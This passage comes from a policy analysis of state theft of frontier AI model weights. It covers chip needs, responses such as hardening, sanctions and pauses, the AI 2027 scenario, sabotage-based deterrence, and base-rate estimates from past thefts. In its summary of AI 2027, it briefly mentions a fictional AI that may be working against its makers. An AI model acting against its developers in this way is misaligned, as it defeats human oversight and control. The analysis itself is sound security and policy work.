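If the model used twice as many parameters per token, the last two rows would need twice as many chips. Even so, a spy agency could run thousands of agents without much difficulty. 80,000 Hours describes four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in 2025 to train a model on about 300 rented servers, or about 2,400 chips at the usual eight per server. They carried their training data in suitcases full of hard drives, and stolen weights could easily be moved the same way.

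China's shortage of computing power would matter more for training the next model and for serving the public. 80,000 Hours says the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. Mint's *Behind the Nvidia affair sits a vast Chinese spying machine* cites a United Nations report that puts the American share of computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at 75% and China's at 15%, a ratio of five to one. On either estimate, China would have the same model after a theft but could run far fewer copies of it, and the American lead would probably start to grow again.

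### What each response could still achieve

Hardening after a theft protects only the next model. Some measures, such as replacing credentials and closing internet connections, take days. But Dean expects the step from SL3 to SL5 to take a year, nearly twice the present gap between American and Chinese models. During that year, the company would probably train a successor, and an intruder who already knew its systems could try to steal that too.

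Sanctions can't undo the theft of model weights, but they can restrict the thief's access to the chips needed to run them. The United States has some leverage because China relies on American chips, which 80,000 Hours expects to provide about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of next year. It also reports that after the United States threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. Such controls could make it hard for a Chinese company to sell a stolen model to millions of people, but they would do much less to stop an intelligence service that needs 1,000 chips.

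A company whose weights are stolen may need to pause development to find the intruder, though a pause won't retrieve them. If the company keeps training on a network the thief still controls, the thief may steal the next model too. This is a reason to stop work on the affected computers while investigators rebuild them, which might take days or weeks, but not to stop research elsewhere. A longer pause would make sense only if the company couldn't secure the next model before training it, which was part of Anthropic's reason for delaying pretraining in November.

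Acceleration could restore the lead, but slowly. If a theft wiped out a lead of six and a half months, a victim working 25% faster than the thief would need 26 months to rebuild it, and one working twice as fast would need six and a half. A second theft would erase the regained lead, so acceleration without hardening mainly produces better models for the thief. Hardening also conflicts with acceleration, because isolated networks and restricted access slow researchers down.

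Protecting the systems a stolen model could attack is one kind of hardening that still works after the theft. If the model is good at finding software flaws, its developer can use it to find them first and help others fix them. Gupta reports that US officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software capable of breaking some encryption standards. According to Daily Sabah, the National Security Agency called AI companies' discoveries a "significant threat" to encryption, although officials added that the risk was not immediate or widespread. The companies have urged everyone to adopt stronger encryption. If such a model were stolen, how quickly people switched to stronger encryption could matter more than any action taken against the thief.

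### The theft in AI 2027

*AI 2027* describes a theft in detail. Its fictional American company, OpenBrain, has reached SL3. Chinese intelligence thinks it can still steal the weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. China must therefore choose between taking the current model and waiting for a better one. Real spies may face the same choice, so the lack of a known theft so far is weaker evidence of good security than it seems.

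AI 2027 describes a scenario in which China steals Agent-2, the newest model of a fictional US company called OpenBrain, in early 2027 with help from an insider. OpenBrain notices an unusual transfer and tells the White House. The government adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team, and the president orders cyberattacks on China's leading AI project. The attacks do little damage because China has already disconnected its main data centres from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan.

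OpenBrain continues development but closes many of the fast internet connections to its data centres, so that copying its next model, Agent-3, would take more than three months. China also tightens its security, and in Dean's forecast it reaches SL5 for weights a few months before the United States, partly because it fears American sabotage. The story splits into a "slowdown" and a "race" ending only later in 2027, after evidence leaks that OpenBrain's AI may be working against its makers. Even in this scenario, the danger of the AI itself, rather than the theft, prompts the decision about whether to slow down.

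The story is a careful account of what informed people expected, based on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people, but it has some weaknesses as a prediction. The exercises are not evidence of what a real president would do. Its authors chose 2027 as the single most likely year for very powerful AI, though they thought it would probably take somewhat longer. They also thought progress during 2027 could be up to five times slower or faster than in the story.

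OpenBrain also learns of the theft very quickly, whereas the CIA took about a year to learn about Vault 7. In Dean's forecast, the US government finds out within a month, which would still be fast. The limit on outgoing traffic may protect Agent-3 less well than it does in the story. If frontier models become smaller, or thieves compress them, China could plausibly steal a second model before OpenBrain reaches SL5.

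### Deterring a rival by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, argues that if one state came close to dominating the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They could start by spying and secretly disrupting training, then launch open cyberattacks on data centres, and finally bomb them. The expectation of sabotage should deter every state from trying to dominate. The paper calls this arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

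The threat is meant to deter a bid for dominance rather than a theft, but a victim could use the same methods on a thief. These methods would work best against a large training run, which needs thousands of chips in a few places for months, and badly against a stolen model that can run on 16 chips. The American president in *AI 2027* tries this kind of retaliation and fails.

A state that can steal its rival's best model has less reason to fear falling hopelessly behind, and so less reason to attack its rival's data centres. If the leading developer reached SL5, that state could no longer steal the model and might find sabotage more attractive. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang still favour securing weights, mainly to keep them away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

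Critics doubt that the threat would be credible. The forecaster Peter Wildeford has argued that states would find it hard to tell how far a rival had got, or how much an attack had set it back. A bid for AI dominance is also harder to recognise than a nuclear strike, because states have not agreed what counts as one. Analysts at RAND have questioned the nuclear comparison too, since a state could spread its computing over many sites and protect it. Attacking data centres in a nuclear-armed country could start a war, even though the targeted project might have failed anyway.

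Hendrycks has replied that large data centres are hard to hide and that deterrence can work without certainty or perfectly clear limits. That is a fair answer for the biggest projects, but a weaker one if a few thousand chips and a stolen model are enough to do serious harm.

### Forecasts of a theft

Dean asked security professionals at AI security workshops whether a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. He reports a "strong consensus" that one would, and takes this as a sign that security was far from good enough to stop states. People who attend such workshops are probably more worried than most, but they also know more about the defences.

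Dean also estimated what share of employees with access to important secrets are spies or work under pressure from China. He assumed 0.5% in 2024, based roughly on the Manhattan Project, rising to 1% in 2026. At a company with 1,000 such employees in 2024 and 2,000 in 2026, that would mean 5 people and then 20. The numbers are guesses, but even a tenth of the 2026 rate would mean about two people.

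There is more direct evidence of attempted theft. Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China’s Nation-State Hacking Operations* cites September 2026 research in which Google observed Chinese hackers targeting private AI research and models at organisations well beyond the AI companies. A group linked to China has also sent deceptive emails to American AI policy specialists since at least April 2025.

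The workshop forecast could come true without the public knowing. A state could steal a model in 2028 and keep the theft secret, and there might still be no confirmed case in 2030.

### How victims of past thefts responded

The table covers 14 known or suspected thefts of designs, code or other technology. It leaves out stolen personnel records and government email, the Llama leak, distillation and containment failures. A dash means no clear public evidence links that response to the theft.

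| Theft | Hardening | Sanctions | Criminal charges | Pause | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, plutonium bomb | – | – | – | – | – |
| Fuchs, nuclear designs | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Khan, centrifuges | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| W-88 warhead | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| F-35 and C-17 data | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| Google, 2009 | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Sinovel, turbine software | – | – | Yes | – | – |
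| Micron, memory chips | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Vault 7 | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Navy contractor, 2018 | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| OpenAI forum | – | – | – | – | – |
| Ding, Google chip files | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Williams, hacking tools | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Fireworks AI | Yes | – | – | – | – |

Some of these entries are debatable. Britain introduced deeper background checks after the Fuchs case, partly under American pressure. The table leaves out the cut in aid to Pakistan and the charges against Wen Ho Lee, because neither was for the theft itself. It also doesn't list the two-week halt to classified computing after the W-88 scandal as a pause.

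Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to turn such counts into probabilities. If *k* of *n* cases had the response, it estimates the probability that the next case will have it as (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The rule initially treats every possible rate as equally likely, and it doesn't give a response zero probability just because it hasn't happened yet.

| Response | Cases out of 14 | Estimate for the next known theft |
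|---|---|---|
| Criminal charges | 8 | 9/16, or 56% |
| Hardening | 6 | 7/16, or 44% |
| Sanctions | 3 | 4/16, or 25% |
| None of the five | 2 | 3/16, or 19% |
| Acceleration | 1 | 2/16, or 13% |
| Pause | 0 | 1/16, or 6% |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because one theft can lead to several responses. They are also very uncertain. Even if the rule's assumptions hold, the true rate for sanctions could easily be anywhere from 8% to 48%. Counting the W-88 halt as a pause would double the estimate for pauses to 13%.

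The choice of cases matters even more. Officials or researchers linked six of the thefts to a foreign state's spies or hackers (Hall, Fuchs, the W-88, the F-35, Google in 2009 and the Navy contractor), and none of the six led to sanctions, which gives an estimate of 1/8, or 13%. But the United States has had a sanctions programme for hacking only since 2015. Of the seven thefts that came to light after that, three led to sanctions, which gives an estimate of 4/9, or 44%. A theft of weights by a state would belong to both groups, and the data don't show which group is the better guide.

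### An illustrative estimate for sanctions

These percentages apply only to thefts that somebody has discovered. For a theft that hasn't happened yet, one has to multiply three chances:

- that the victim detects it within a year
- that the government then publicly identifies the culprit
- that it then imposes sanctions

The table provides an estimate for only the third probability. Governments brought charges in eight cases and imposed sanctions in three of those, so the rule gives 4/10, or 40%. The starting values of 60% and 50% for the first two are illustrative assumptions. The chance of sanctions would then be 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 12%.

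| Assumption | Detection | Attribution | Sanctions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 60% | 50% | 40% | 12% |
| Better monitoring | 90% | 50% | 40% | 18% |
| Evidence the government can publish | 60% | 80% | 40% | 19% |
| Fear of upsetting a trade truce | 60% | 50% | 10% | 3% |
| Everything favours sanctions | 90% | 80% | 60% | 43% |
| Everything works against them | 30% | 30% | 10% | 1% |

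Plausible inputs give results from about 1% to 43%, so the 12% is very uncertain. The calculation is more useful for comparing improvements. Doubling any one input doubles the result, but detection can't double because it starts at 60%, while a government could double the 40% by punishing thieves more consistently. The delays over distillation suggest that political reluctance can hold back sanctions even when agencies have publicly named the companies.

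### Why known cases mislead

Some of these thefts, such as those by Williams and Ding, became widely known only because they were prosecuted. The table includes too few thefts that drew no response, so it overstates how often thefts lead to charges.

Secret thefts could change the estimates a lot. If there was one secret theft without sanctions for each of the 14 known thefts, the estimate for sanctions would fall from 25% to 4/30, or 13%. With four for each known theft, it would fall to 4/72, or about 6%. Hidden cases could also raise some estimates, because a company may harden its systems or stop work without telling anyone.

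A government might also respond more strongly to losing frontier weights than past cases suggest. In most of the thefts in the table, the victim lost a product, a contract or part of a lead. Officials might see a frontier model as closer to the atomic bomb, and the Fuchs case is the only one in which the victim visibly accelerated its own programme after the theft.
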